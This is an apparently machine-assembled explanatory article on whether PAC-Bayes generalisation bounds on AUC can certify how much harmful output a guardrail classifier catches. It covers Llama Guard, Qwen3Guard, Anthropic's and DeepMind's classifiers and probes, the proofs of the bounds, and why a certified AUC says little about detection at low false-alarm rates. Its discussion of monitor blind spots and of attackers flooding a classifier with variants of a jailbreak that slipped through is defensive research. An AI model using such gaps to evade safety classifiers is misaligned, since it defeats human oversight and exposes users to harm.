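# Can a PAC-Bayes bound on AUC guarantee how much harmful output a classifier will catch?

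## Harmful-output classifiers, detection rates and what a guarantee has to say

A harmful-output classifier is a model that scores a user's prompt, a language model's response, or both together for harmfulness. Companies that run chatbots and coding agents use these classifiers to stop the main model from, for example, giving a user instructions for making a nerve agent. Developers test a classifier on labelled examples, but they also need to know how it will do on text that nobody has labelled yet. Statistical learning theory addresses this with generalisation bounds, which use a finite sample to limit a classifier's error over everything its data source could produce. PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") are one family of generalisation bounds. Some of them limit the error in AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks harmful items above harmless ones.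 Operators want to know what share of the harmful output the classifier will catch, and it is an open question whether a bound on AUC can provide that number.

### From a score to a decision

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these systems, calls them "guardrails" and describes how they usually work. A guardrail inspects the prompt before it reaches the main model, the response before it reaches the user, or the main model's internal activations in between. It returns a verdict of allow or block, and if it blocks, the user receives a stock refusal.

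Llama Guard 3 is a typical harmful-output classifier. Meta made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, a general language model, in its 8-billion-parameter version, so it gives its verdict by generating the word "safe" or "unsafe". If the verdict is "unsafe", it also lists which of fourteen categories of harm apply. An operator who wants a score can take the probability that the first token is "unsafe" and compare it with a threshold, as described in Meta's documentation for the model, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*. In *Tutorial*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, LuisVasquezBSC computed this score for an exchange about how to kill a process in Linux. It was only about 0.00004, despite the word "kill".

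The operator chooses the threshold, and the right choice depends on what the operator counts as harmful. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model with three labels: safe, unsafe, and "controversial" for content whose harmfulness varies with context or policy. Strict mode counts controversial cases as unsafe and loose mode counts them as safe, so the two modes work like two thresholds on one scale. The report compares them by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items flagged with the share of flags that are right. For the 8-billion-parameter version, loose mode scores higher on the prompts in the ToxicChat benchmark (82.8 against 68.9), while strict mode scores higher on the Aegis benchmark (91.4 against 76.0). The Qwen Team attributes this to conflicting policies across safety datasets.

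A high score also doesn't have to end in a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic researchers built to guard the company's Claude models. A classifier that needs little compute reads every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to one that needs more. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute, and the user never notices. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when the biology classifiers for Claude Fable 5 flag a request, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers it instead.

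### Ten scores

Suppose a classifier gives five harmful exchanges the scores 0.97, 0.91, 0.78, 0.62 and 0.35, and five harmless ones 0.84, 0.41, 0.22, 0.10 and 0.03. The operator sets the threshold at 0.5. Four of the five harmful items score above it, which makes the detection rate (or true positive rate, or recall) 80% and the miss rate 20%. One harmless item, at 0.84, also scores above it, so the false-alarm rate (or false positive rate) is 20%. Moving the threshold changes both rates:

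| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 40% |

The ROC curve is the plot of detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold slides from the top of the scale to the bottom. AUC is the area under that curve, and it has a second meaning that needs no threshold at all. Lukasik, Menon and colleagues (2025), in *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels*, define it as the fraction of harmful-harmless pairs in which the harmful item gets the higher score, with half credit for a tie:

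$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Pr\big(s(X^+) > s(X^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big(s(X^+) = s(X^-)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the score, $X^+$ a random harmful item and $X^-$ a random harmless one. The ten scores form 25 pairs of one harmful and one harmless item. The harmful items at 0.97 and 0.91 each score above all five harmless ones, those at 0.78 and 0.62 each score above all but the harmless item at 0.84, and the one at 0.35 scores above three. That makes 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 21 correctly ordered pairs, so the AUC is 21/25 = 0.84. The area under the curve gives the same value. The curve has height 0.4 over the first fifth of the horizontal axis, 0.8 over the next fifth and 1 over the rest, so the area is 0.08 + 0.16 + 0.60 = 0.84. The ranking risk is one minus AUC, or 0.16. With no ties, it is the chance that a random pair is in the wrong order. A PAC-Bayes bound on AUC limits this risk.

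Half of the ten items are harmful, a prevalence far above that of real traffic. Replacing each harmless item with a thousand copies of itself lowers the prevalence to about 0.1% but leaves the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the AUC unchanged. (Lukasik and colleagues note that, in general, AUC does not depend on the proportion of positives.) At the threshold of 0.5, the classifier then flags a thousand harmless exchanges instead of one, along with the same four harmful ones.

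### Why the false-alarm rate has to be low

The same arithmetic applies to Llama Guard 3. On Meta's internal test of English responses, it has a detection rate of 93.1%, a false-alarm rate of 4.0% and a precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) of 94.7%. From these figures, roughly 43% of the test items must have been harmful. If only one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, an assumed rate but a more plausible one for a general chatbot, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 0.2%, or some 430 false alarms for every harmful response caught.

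Operators therefore run classifiers at much lower false-alarm rates. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on Anthropic's production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, where it scored live exchanges without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries, whereas the company's first published system had refused 0.38%. Both figures include justified flags or refusals as well as mistaken ones. Since nearly all queries are harmless, the newer system's false-alarm rate is at most about 0.05%.

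In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) use probes, small classifiers that read the main model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Because real attacks are so rare, they chose the threshold by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They gave less weight to false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. In line with these weights, their selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.71% of the lookalikes in testing.

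Conversation length also matters. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, set their thresholds by whole sessions because a single false flag can interrupt harmless work. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of messages, independently of one another, it would interrupt nearly 10% of harmless 100-message sessions.

The Reflection AI team's measurements also show that a false-alarm rate depends on both the threshold and the traffic. The team chose thresholds that flagged at most 1% of harmless sessions in their validation data, then kept those thresholds fixed. The same classifier flagged 0.09% of sessions in a collection of ordinary coding sessions and 2.00% of harmless requests from a cybersecurity benchmark.

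Developers accept many more false alarms where they think a miss could be catastrophic. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, and in August 2026 released a retrained classifier that cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. For the cybersecurity classifiers of the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin that catches some harmless uses. Such a policy is more tolerable when flagged users still get an answer from another model. For general traffic, though, a useful guarantee must cover the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1% or well below.

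### What a generalisation bound promises

A developer has a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled items drawn from some source $D$, and a classifier $h$. The classifier's error rate on the sample is a known number. Its true risk $R_D(h)$, the error rate over everything $D$ could produce, is unknown. A generalisation bound is a recipe for computing a number $B$ from the sample such that

$$\Pr_{S\sim D^n}\big(R_D(h) \le B(S,h,\delta)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

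With confidence $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, the true risk is at most $B$. The value of $B$ for one trained classifier is its certificate. In a PAC-Bayes bound, $B$ grows with the risk measured on the sample and with how far the learned classifier is from a starting point fixed in advance.

The confidence level applies to the draw of the sample. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) set $\delta$ at 0.05 in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, where they certify guard models like Llama Guard. If a hundred teams each drew a fresh sample and computed a certificate at that level, we would expect at most five certificates to be false, and no team could tell from its own certificate whether it was one of them. The risk is an average over the source. A ranking risk of 0.04 could come from small errors spread evenly over all harmful items, or entirely from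 one attack style that makes up 4% of those items and scores below every harmless item.

A generalisation bound covers unseen items only if they are drawn independently from the same source $D$ as the sample. The traffic that arrives after the certificate is issued may include things $D$ would never have produced, and the bound does not cover those. Lamb and colleagues' certificates concern error rate and calibration instead of AUC, but they explicitly rest on the same kind of assumption. The prompts must keep coming from the same distribution, and the model whose responses the guard classifies must keep its weights, system prompt and decoding procedure (the method of picking each next word). The distribution may contain adversarial prompts. If a tenth of the sample consists of a known kind of jailbreak (a prompt built to get around a model's safeguards), the certificate covers future traffic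 with the same proportion of that kind. They write that the certificate needs recomputing when a change in deployment alters the distribution.

### The operator's requirement and four premises

A precise version of what an operator might ask for is this: a detection rate of at least 90% at a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, on next month's traffic. Write $Q$ for the distribution of next month's traffic and $t$ for the threshold, which the operator has to set today. The requirement is then

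$$\Pr_Q\big(s(X)>t \mid \text{harmful}\big) \ge 0.90 \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_Q\big(s(X)>t \mid \text{harmless}\big) \le 0.01$$

The figures are illustrative, though not extreme: 1% is the stricter of the two settings that Alfano and colleagues used, and twenty times Anthropic's flag rate. A PAC-Bayes certificate on AUC, by contrast, has the form

$$\Pr_D\big(s(X^+) < s(X^-)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{with confidence } 1-\delta$$

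The certificate does not involve $t$, and its distribution is $D$. Deriving the requirement from the certificate takes four premises, any of which can fail while the others hold.

1. The bound is tight. A scorer that guesses at random already has a ranking risk of 0.5, so a certificate with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ may be perfectly true and tell the operator nothing of use.

2. The bound covers the classifier actually deployed. PAC-Bayes bounds in their standard form concern a classifier picked at random from a learned distribution, whereas operators run a single fixed one. Lamb and colleagues get round this by putting all the weight of the distribution on one classifier. Later engineering can reopen the gap. Meta's compressed 8-bit version of Llama Guard 3 detects 92.5% of harmful English responses where the original detects 93.1%, a trivial loss, but formally it is a different classifier. Anthropic's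 production system adds together weighted scores from two models, and a certificate for either model alone would not apply to the sum.

3. AUC fixes the detection rate at the threshold used. On the cybersecurity benchmark mentioned above, the classifier that Alfano and colleagues trained has an AUC of 0.962, which sounds excellent. At the threshold meant for 1% false alarms it catches 67.6% of the harmful requests.

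4. Traffic stays i.i.d., that is, independent and identically distributed: $Q$ is the same as $D$, and each item arrives independently of the rest. An attacker who finds one prompt that gets through and sends a thousand variants of it the next day breaks both conditions at once.

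## How a PAC-Bayes bound on AUC is derived

Two of the premises above, that the bound is tight and that it covers the deployed classifier, depend on how the bound is derived. PAC-Bayes bounds on AUC adapt an older bound on the ordinary error rate. One step in the older bound's proof fails when the observations are pairs of items instead of single items.

### The bound for independent items

Let $\hat R(h)$ be the error rate of a classifier $h$ on a sample of $m$ independent labelled items, and $R(h)$ its true error rate. Before seeing the sample, the developer fixes a prior $P$, which is a probability distribution over classifiers. After seeing it, the developer chooses a posterior $Q$, a second distribution that usually gives more weight to classifiers that did well. (From here on, $Q$ stands for the posterior and no longer for next month's traffic.) Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel (2009),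 in *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data*, state the standard bound as follows. With confidence $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat e_Q \,\|\, e_Q) \le \frac{1}{m}\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{m+1}{\delta}\right]$$

Here $\hat e_Q$ is the sample error rate averaged over classifiers drawn from $Q$, and $e_Q$ is the average of their true error rates. The lower-case kl measures how far apart two probabilities are:

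$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) = q\,(\ln q - \ln p) + (1-q)\,\big(\ln(1-q) - \ln(1-p)\big)$$

The lower-case kl is zero when $p=q$ and grows as $p$ moves away from $q$. The upper-case KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, similarly measures how far the posterior $Q$ is from the prior $P$. It is the average of $\ln(Q(h)/P(h))$ over classifiers drawn from $Q$. If the posterior gives no weight to classifiers that held half of the prior's weight and doubles the weight of the others, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the posterior puts all its weight on one classifier that had a millionth of the prior's weight, the divergence is $\ln 10^6$, or about 13.8.

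The inequality limits kl, but the developer needs a limit on the true error rate. That limit is the largest $p$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(\hat e_Q\|p)$ does not exceed the right-hand side. Because kl increases as $p$ rises above $\hat e_Q$, a computer can find this value by repeatedly halving an interval. Suppose there are 1,000 items, the sample error rate is 2%, the divergence is 5 and $\delta$ is 0.05. The right-hand side is then $(5+9.90)/1000 = 0.0149$, which gives $p = 0.054$. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is at most 5.4%.

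A cruder inversion of the bound uses the inequality $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) \ge 2(p-q)^2$ and would give 10.6% in the same example. The exact inversion gives a tighter bound because error counts fluctuate less when errors are rare. With no errors on the sample, the exact inversion would give 1.5%.

### The proof in three steps

The proof that Ralaivola and colleagues use follows earlier ones by Matthias Seeger and John Langford. It starts with a single classifier $h$ that nobody chose by looking at the sample. The number of errors $k$ that $h$ makes on $m$ independent items has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $m$ tosses of a biased coin. From this one can work out the average, over all samples, of an exponential that becomes huge whenever the sample error rate is misleading:

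$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{m\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\|R(h))}\right] = \sum_{k=0}^{m} b_k \le m+1$$

The powers of the true error rate in the exponential cancel those in the binomial probabilities, so the sum no longer depends on that rate. Each remaining term $b_k$ is the probability that a coin with bias $k/m$ lands heads exactly $k$ times in $m$ tosses. There are $m+1$ terms, each at most 1, so their sum is at most $m+1$. This limit also holds for the average over classifiers drawn from $P$, because the developer fixed the prior before drawing the sample.

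The second step applies Markov's inequality. A non-negative quantity with an average of at most $m+1$ exceeds $(m+1)/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$, so the prior's average of the exponential is at most $(m+1)/\delta$ with confidence $1-\delta$. The derivation has not used the posterior so far.

The third step moves from the prior to the posterior. For any function $g$ of the classifier and any $Q$,

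$$\ln \mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\,e^{g(h)} \ge \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\,g(h) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$$

One proves this by rewriting the average over $P$ as an average over $Q$ with weights $P(h)/Q(h)$, and then using the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Putting $g(h) = m\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\|R(h))$ gives

$$m\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\|R(h)) \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{m+1}{\delta}$$

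Finally, kl is convex, so the kl of the averages is no larger than the average of the kls. Dividing by $m$ gives the bound. The third step holds for all posteriors at once, so the developer may choose $Q$ with any learning algorithm and look at the data as often as needed.

### Why pairs break the proof

AUC is an average over pairs, and pairs that share an item are not independent. In the earlier example with ten scores, four of the 25 pairs are in the wrong order, and three of those four contain the same harmless item, the one that scored 0.84. If the developer had not drawn that item, one pair in 20 would have been in the wrong order, and the AUC would have been 0.95 instead of 0.84. Because of this dependence, the number of wrongly ordered pairs does not follow a binomial distribution, so the first step of the proof fails.

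A bound on the error rate can't replace a bound on AUC, because two scorers with the same error rate can have different AUCs. In *Generalization Bounds for the Area Under the ROC Curve*, Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues (2005) give an example in which two scorers each misclassify two items from the same set of eight, but one has an AUC of 12/16 and the other has an AUC of 8/16.

Agarwal and colleagues dealt with the dependence by asking how much a single item can matter. Replacing one harmful item in a sample with $\ell^+$ harmful and $\ell^-$ harmless ones changes the AUC by at most $1/\ell^+$, and replacing a harmless one changes it by at most $1/\ell^-$. An inequality due to Colin McDiarmid turns such limits into a probability. For a scorer fixed in advance, the chance that the sample AUC is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

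$$2\exp\left(-\frac{2\,\ell^+\ell^-\varepsilon^2}{\ell^+ + \ell^-}\right)$$

For a scorer learned from the same sample, they added a penalty for the richness of the class $F$ it came from. If $F$ is finite, the penalty is $\ln|F|$. If $F$ is infinite, the penalty is the logarithm of a "rank-shatter coefficient", which counts the different ways the class can order harmful items against harmless ones. Ralaivola and colleagues say that such coefficients can be hard to assess accurately. A PAC-Bayes bound replaces them with the divergence between two distributions the developer chooses.

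*Closing the Approximation Gap of Partial AUC Optimization* (2025) again notes that the usual techniques for independent losses do not apply to AUC losses, which are computed over pairs. Researchers have mostly turned to new measures of complexity, as Agarwal and colleagues did, or to algorithmic stability, which limits how much the learned model changes when one training item changes.

### Colouring the pairs

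Ralaivola and colleagues reuse the original proof by sorting the dependent pairs into groups of mutually independent pairs. They run the first step of the proof inside each group and combine the results.

The derivation uses a dependency graph, in which each point is a harmful-harmless pair and a line joins two points if their pairs share an item. If the points are coloured so that no line joins two of the same colour, pairs of the same colour share no items. The smallest number of colours needed is the graph's chromatic number.

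Take four harmful items, A to D, and two harmless ones, 1 and 2. They form eight pairs:

| | Harmless 1 | Harmless 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | red | yellow |
| Harmful B | blue | red |
| Harmful C | green | blue |
| Harmful D | yellow | green |

At least four colours are needed, because the four pairs in the first column all contain harmless item 1 and must have different colours. Four are enough, since no colour appears twice in any row or column. Each colour covers two pairs with no item in common, such as A1 and B2, so the bound treats the eight pairs as two independent observations.

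Some graphs allow a slightly better deal. In a fractional cover, a point can belong to several groups in part, as long as its shares add up to one. The smallest possible total weight of the groups is the fractional chromatic number, $\chi^*$. A ring of five points needs three colours, for example, but its fractional chromatic number is 2.5. The general theorem of Ralaivola and colleagues covers any $m$ observations that share one distribution but depend on each other in a known pattern. With confidence $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

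$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat e_Q\|e_Q) \le \frac{\chi^*}{m}\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{m+\chi^*}{\delta\,\chi^*}\right]$$

The ratio $m/\chi^*$ replaces the sample size. For independent data $\chi^*$ is 1, so the formula reduces to the original bound. The authors described their results as the first PAC-Bayes bounds for dependent data that they knew of. The paper also extends them to data whose dependence fades over time.

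### The AUC theorem

In a sample with $\ell^+$ harmful and $\ell^-$ harmless items, there are $\ell^+\ell^-$ pairs. The colouring in the table works for any such sample, and it always needs as many colours as the commoner class has items. Each colour then holds as many pairs as the rarer class has items. Write $\ell_{\min}$ for that smaller count. The theorem says that, with confidence $1-\delta$, every posterior over scorers satisfies

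$$\mathrm{kl}\left(\hat e_Q^{\mathrm{AUC}}\,\middle\|\,e_Q^{\mathrm{AUC}}\right) \le \frac{1}{\ell_{\min}}\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{\ell_{\min}+1}{\delta}\right]$$

where $\hat e_Q^{\mathrm{AUC}}$ and $e_Q^{\mathrm{AUC}}$ are the ranking risks on the sample and on the whole source, averaged over scorers drawn from $Q$. It is the original bound with $\ell_{\min}$ in place of $m$.

The dependency graph depends on how many items of each class turn up, which is random. Following Agarwal and colleagues, Ralaivola and colleagues therefore first prove the bound for every fixed sequence of labels. If the bound fails with probability at most $\delta$ for every fixed sequence, it also fails with probability at most $\delta$ when the labels are random. Because the bound holds for any fixed sequence, a developer can collect harmful and harmless items separately, provided that the items of each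 class are independent draws from the traffic of that class. Without separate collection, the developer would have to label ten million exchanges to find 1,000 harmful ones at a prevalence of one in 10,000.

The theorem counts a pair as wrong only if the harmful item scores strictly lower. Ties therefore count as correct, and a scorer that gave every item the same score would have a ranking risk of zero. With the usual half credit for ties, its risk would be 0.5. A developer whose scores are rounded to a few digits can break the ties by adding a tiny random number to each score before computing the bound.

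Suppose a sample contains 1,000 harmful and 99,000 harmless items, and the average sample AUC of scorers drawn from the posterior is 0.98. There are 99 million pairs, but the bound counts 1,000 observations. The arithmetic is the same as in the example for error rates. With a divergence of 5 and $\delta=0.05$, the ranking risk is at most 0.054, and the AUC is at least 0.946. Other sample sizes and divergences, with the sample AUC still at 0.98, give these guarantees:

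| Harmful items in the sample | AUC guaranteed if KL = 5 | AUC guaranteed if KL = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The certificate of 0.01 is vacuous because random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. As long as harmful items are the rarer class, adding more harmless data would not change any of these numbers.

Counting 99 million pairs as 1,000 observations is wasteful for some scorers, but a bound that holds for every distribution has to allow for the worst case. Agarwal and colleagues cite older statistical results on how much the sample AUC of a scorer with true AUC $A$ can vary from sample to sample. In the best case the variance is $A(1-A)/(\ell^+\ell^-)$, as if every pair were independent. In the worst case it is $A(1-A)/\ell_{\min}$. The worst case arises, for example, when a classifier scores harmful items that use one attack style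 below every harmless item, and all other harmful items above every harmless item. Its sample AUC is then the share of harmful items that don't use that style, so the harmless items add no information.

The bound of Agarwal and colleagues depends on $1/\ell^+ + 1/\ell^-$, which is larger than $1/\ell_{\min}$ but at most twice as large. When harmful items are rare, the sum is nearly equal to $1/\ell_{\min}$.

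### What the divergence costs for a linear scorer

Ralaivola and colleagues work out the divergence explicitly for linear scorers, which multiply each feature of an item by a weight and add up the results, as the simplest activation probes do. The prior is a standard Gaussian distribution over the weights, centred on zero. The posterior is the same Gaussian, shifted a distance $\mu$ in the direction of the learned weights. The divergence is then $\mu^2/2$, whatever the number of features.

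The developer chooses $\mu$, trading sample risk against divergence. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change how a linear scorer ranks anything, but it does change how often random draws around the learned weights agree with them. For a correctly ranked pair, let $\gamma$ be the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the difference of the two items' features. The share of draws that rank the pair wrongly is $\Phi(-\mu\gamma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. For a narrowly ranked pair with $\gamma = 0.1$, a shift of $\mu = 3.2$ leaves 38% of draws wrong, while a shift of $\mu = 31.6$ leaves 0.08% wrong. Those shifts correspond to the divergences of 5 and 500 in the table. A scorer that separates the classes by a wide margin needs only a small shift to get a good certificate. One that gets many pairs right only narrowly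 will have either a higher sample risk or a higher divergence.

Ralaivola and colleagues expected this linear bound to be accurate in practice because it closely resembles a bound for ordinary classification that had proved accurate. They left simulations for later work, so their paper contains no certificate for a real dataset.

### Ranking all pairs instead of harmful-harmless pairs

The same paper contains a second ranking bound that is easy to confuse with the AUC theorem. It bounds the probability $R_{\mathrm{rank}}$ that the scorer puts a harmless item above a harmful one when two items are drawn at random from all traffic, whatever their labels. The effective sample size here is $\lfloor \ell/2\rfloor$, half the number $\ell$ of labelled items, rounded down, because one can shuffle the items and split them into $\lfloor \ell/2\rfloor$ pairs with no item in common. Giving every possible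 shuffle the same weight produces the fractional cover that the theorem needs.

For rare harms this looks like a bargain. A sample of 100,000 exchanges with 100 harmful ones has an effective size of 100 under the AUC theorem and 50,000 under the general one. But the two bounds limit different quantities. A mistake is possible only if exactly one of the two items is harmful, and at prevalence $\pi$ this has probability $2\pi(1-\pi)$. Hence

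$$R_{\mathrm{rank}} = 2\pi(1-\pi)\,(1-\mathrm{AUC})$$

Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis give the same identity in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*. At a prevalence of 0.001, the factor $2\pi(1-\pi)$ is about 0.002, so a bound on $R_{\mathrm{rank}}$ must be multiplied by about 500 to give a bound on one minus AUC. Even a scorer that guesses at random has a ranking risk of only about 0.001 at this prevalence.

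In the sample with 100 harmful exchanges, suppose again that the AUC is 0.98, the divergence is 5 and $\delta$ is 0.05. The general bound gives an $R_{\mathrm{rank}}$ of at most 0.00052. Multiplying by 500 converts this to an upper bound of 0.26 on $1 - \mathrm{AUC}$, so the AUC is at least 0.74. The AUC theorem guarantees at least 0.82 from the same data. The conversion also requires the true prevalence, and an estimate based on 100 harmful items is uncertain. The meaning of a bound on "ranking risk" therefore depends on which pairs it averages over.

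### Bounds that describe a rate of learning

Much of the theory on AUC answers a different question, which is how quickly a learning method approaches the best possible scorer as data accumulate. Ridgway, Alquier and colleagues (2014), in *PAC-Bayesian AUC classification and scoring*, studied this for linear scorers. They used a Gibbs posterior, which takes the prior and shrinks the weight of each scorer exponentially with its risk on the sample:

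$$\pi_\gamma(\theta\mid \text{data}) \propto \pi(\theta)\,e^{-\gamma R_n(\theta)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the vector of weights, $R_n$ is the sample risk over all pairs, and $\gamma$, which is unrelated to the cosine above, sets how strongly the data influence the posterior. The posterior equals the prior at $\gamma=0$ and concentrates on the scorers with the lowest sample risk as $\gamma$ grows.

They analysed two priors. With an independent Gaussian prior on each of $d$ weights, and with no special assumption about noise, they prove that the average risk of scorers drawn from the posterior exceeds the best linear scorer's risk by at most

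$$\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{d\ln n + \ln(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $\alpha$ is a constant. The second result needs a margin assumption. Roughly, a scorer whose risk is close to the minimum must also make nearly the same mistakes as the ideal scorer. This holds when an item's content almost settles its label. The extra term then shrinks much faster, as $(d\ln n)/n$, although the bound now allows twice the gap between the best linear scorer and the ideal one. The assumption is doubtful for harmful output, because datasets that follow different policies label the same borderline content differently.

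The other prior, called spike-and-slab, makes most weights likely to be close to zero. With this prior and the margin assumption, the bound depends on the number of features only through its logarithm, which is multiplied by the number of weights that matter. This suits problems where only a few of thousands of features are informative.

None of these results yields a certificate. The constant $\alpha$ depends on properties of the unknown source. With 1,000 features and 100,000 items, the expression multiplying $\alpha$ is 0.34 without the margin assumption and 0.12 with it, but $\alpha$ is unknown and could be 0.1 or 100. The results also limit only excess risk, which is how much a scorer's risk exceeds the ideal scorer's, and the ideal scorer's risk is unknown. Ridgway and colleagues derive an inequality that involves the measured sample risk and use it to tune the prior, but it contains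 the ideal scorer's risk on both sides. The recommended value of $\gamma$ also depends on an unknown constant, so they choose $\gamma$ by cross-validation, trying several values on held-out parts of the data. The risk in their theorems is the risk over all pairs, so the prevalence factor also applies.

The method worked well. On a credit dataset it reached an AUC of 0.795, against 0.756 for Bayesian logistic regression. On a glass-classification dataset with 1% of items in the smaller class, it reached 0.984 against 0.903. Logistic regression was ahead on three of the six datasets, by smaller margins. The theorems do not guarantee any of these measured AUCs.

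The sample AUC averages over all pairs, so it usually varies less than an estimate from $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ separate pairs. The simplest bounds don't use this. Clémençon and colleagues had already pointed out that those bounds would hold just as well if the data were split in half and each item in one half were compared with a single item in the other. They also showed that an analysis that tracks the variance gives much faster rates when the noise is low. Ralaivola and colleagues suggested that PAC-Bayes bounds might exploit the same effect, but they did not pursue it. *Concentration Inequalities for Two-Sample Rank Processes with Application to Bipartite Ranking* (Clémençon, Limnios and Vayatis, 2021) later extended the variance argument from AUC to a wide family of ranking criteria, some of which emphasise the top of the list.

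*Randomized Pairwise Learning with Adaptive Sampling* (Zhou, Lei and Kabán, 2025) gives a more recent PAC-Bayes analysis of stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks and many other models. The method adjusts the weights slightly after each small batch of randomly chosen examples, and the paper considers a version that uses one pair at a time. The prior is a uniform distribution over the sequences of pairs that the algorithm might pick, and the posterior is any rule for picking pairs that depends on the data. This describes the algorithm better than a distribution over weights would, and it covers training schemes that favour hard examples. The gap between the true and the sample risk shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. But the results require a convex loss, meaning one without separate valleys where training could get stuck, and the loss of a neural network is not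 convex in its weights. The bounds also leave out their constants. They therefore can't certify a guard model such as Llama Guard.

### From a random scorer to the deployed one

The AUC theorem bounds the average ranking risk of scorers drawn from the posterior. In the example above, that average was at most 0.054, but an operator who drew one scorer and kept it could get a much worse one. By Markov's inequality, up to a tenth of the draws could have a ranking risk of 0.54 or more, which is worse than guessing. Drawing a new scorer for every exchange wouldn't help, because the theorem covers only pairs of items scored by the same scorer.

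One standard fix is a majority vote. For each pair, all the scorers vote, weighted by the posterior, on which item should rank higher. The vote is wrong only if the scorers that rank the pair wrongly hold at least half the weight. If their average share of the weight is $e_Q$, then by Markov's inequality their share can reach one half on at most $2e_Q$ of the pairs, so the vote's ranking risk is at most twice the average risk. In the example, this limits the vote's risk to 0.108, which means an AUC of at least 0.89. Ralaivola and colleagues mention that Langford and John Shawe-Taylor proved a tighter limit than this doubling for ordinary classifiers with wide margins.

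For ranking, the vote also may not correspond to any score. Suppose three scorers order three items as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two out of three put A above B, two out of three put B above C, and two out of three put C above A. No single score can reproduce these preferences, so the operator has nothing to compare with a threshold. Linear scorers with the Gaussian posterior described above avoid this problem. The draws are spread symmetrically around the learned weights, so the majority always agrees with the scorer that uses those weights. The operator can deploy that one scorer, with a risk bound of twice the certified risk. Neural networks lack this symmetry. Averaging the scores of many randomly perturbed copies would produce a usable score, but the voting argument doesn't cover it.

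The other fix is to put all of the posterior's probability on the classifier that will be deployed. The average risk over the posterior is then that classifier's risk, so no doubling is needed. But the divergence becomes $\ln(1/P(h))$, which is finite only if the prior gave this classifier positive probability. A Gaussian prior over weights gives every individual setting zero probability, so the prior has to be discrete. If a developer picks one of a million candidates that were listed in advance with equal probability, the divergence is 13.8. With 1,000 harmful items and a sample AUC of 0.98, the guaranteed AUC is 0.933. For the same choice and 99,000 harmless items, the finite-class bound of Agarwal and colleagues gives 0.886, because it doesn't get tighter when the sample risk is low.

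The list of candidates must be short compared with the number of settings the weights could encode. A uniform prior over every possible setting of 8 billion 8-bit weights would give a divergence of about 44 billion, compared with only a few thousand harmful items. Lamb and colleagues made point-mass posteriors workable for guard models by choosing other priors. In the extreme case, the developer finishes the classifier before drawing the certification sample and puts all of the prior's probability on that classifier. The divergence is then zero, and the guaranteed AUC in the example rises to 0.954. The bound becomes a held-out test bound, which holds regardless of how the classifier was trained.

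## What a certified AUC implies about the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate

Suppose an operator needs a deployed classifier to detect at least 90% of harmful outputs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A PAC-Bayes bound that guarantees an AUC of at least 0.99 does not guarantee this. AUC is the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, and the rates from 0 to 1% make up only a hundredth of that range. A classifier could catch almost nothing at those rates and still have an AUC of about 0.99.

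### The worst case

Write $T(u)$ for the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of $u$, so that the AUC is the area under $T$. Suppose the AUC is at least $1-\varepsilon$, and let $d = T(\alpha)$ be the detection rate at the operator's false-alarm rate $\alpha$. Lowering the threshold never reduces the detection rate, so the curve is no higher than $d$ up to $\alpha$, and no higher than 1 after that. Hence

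$$1-\varepsilon \le \mathrm{AUC} \le \alpha d + (1-\alpha), \quad\text{which gives}\quad d \ge 1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}$$

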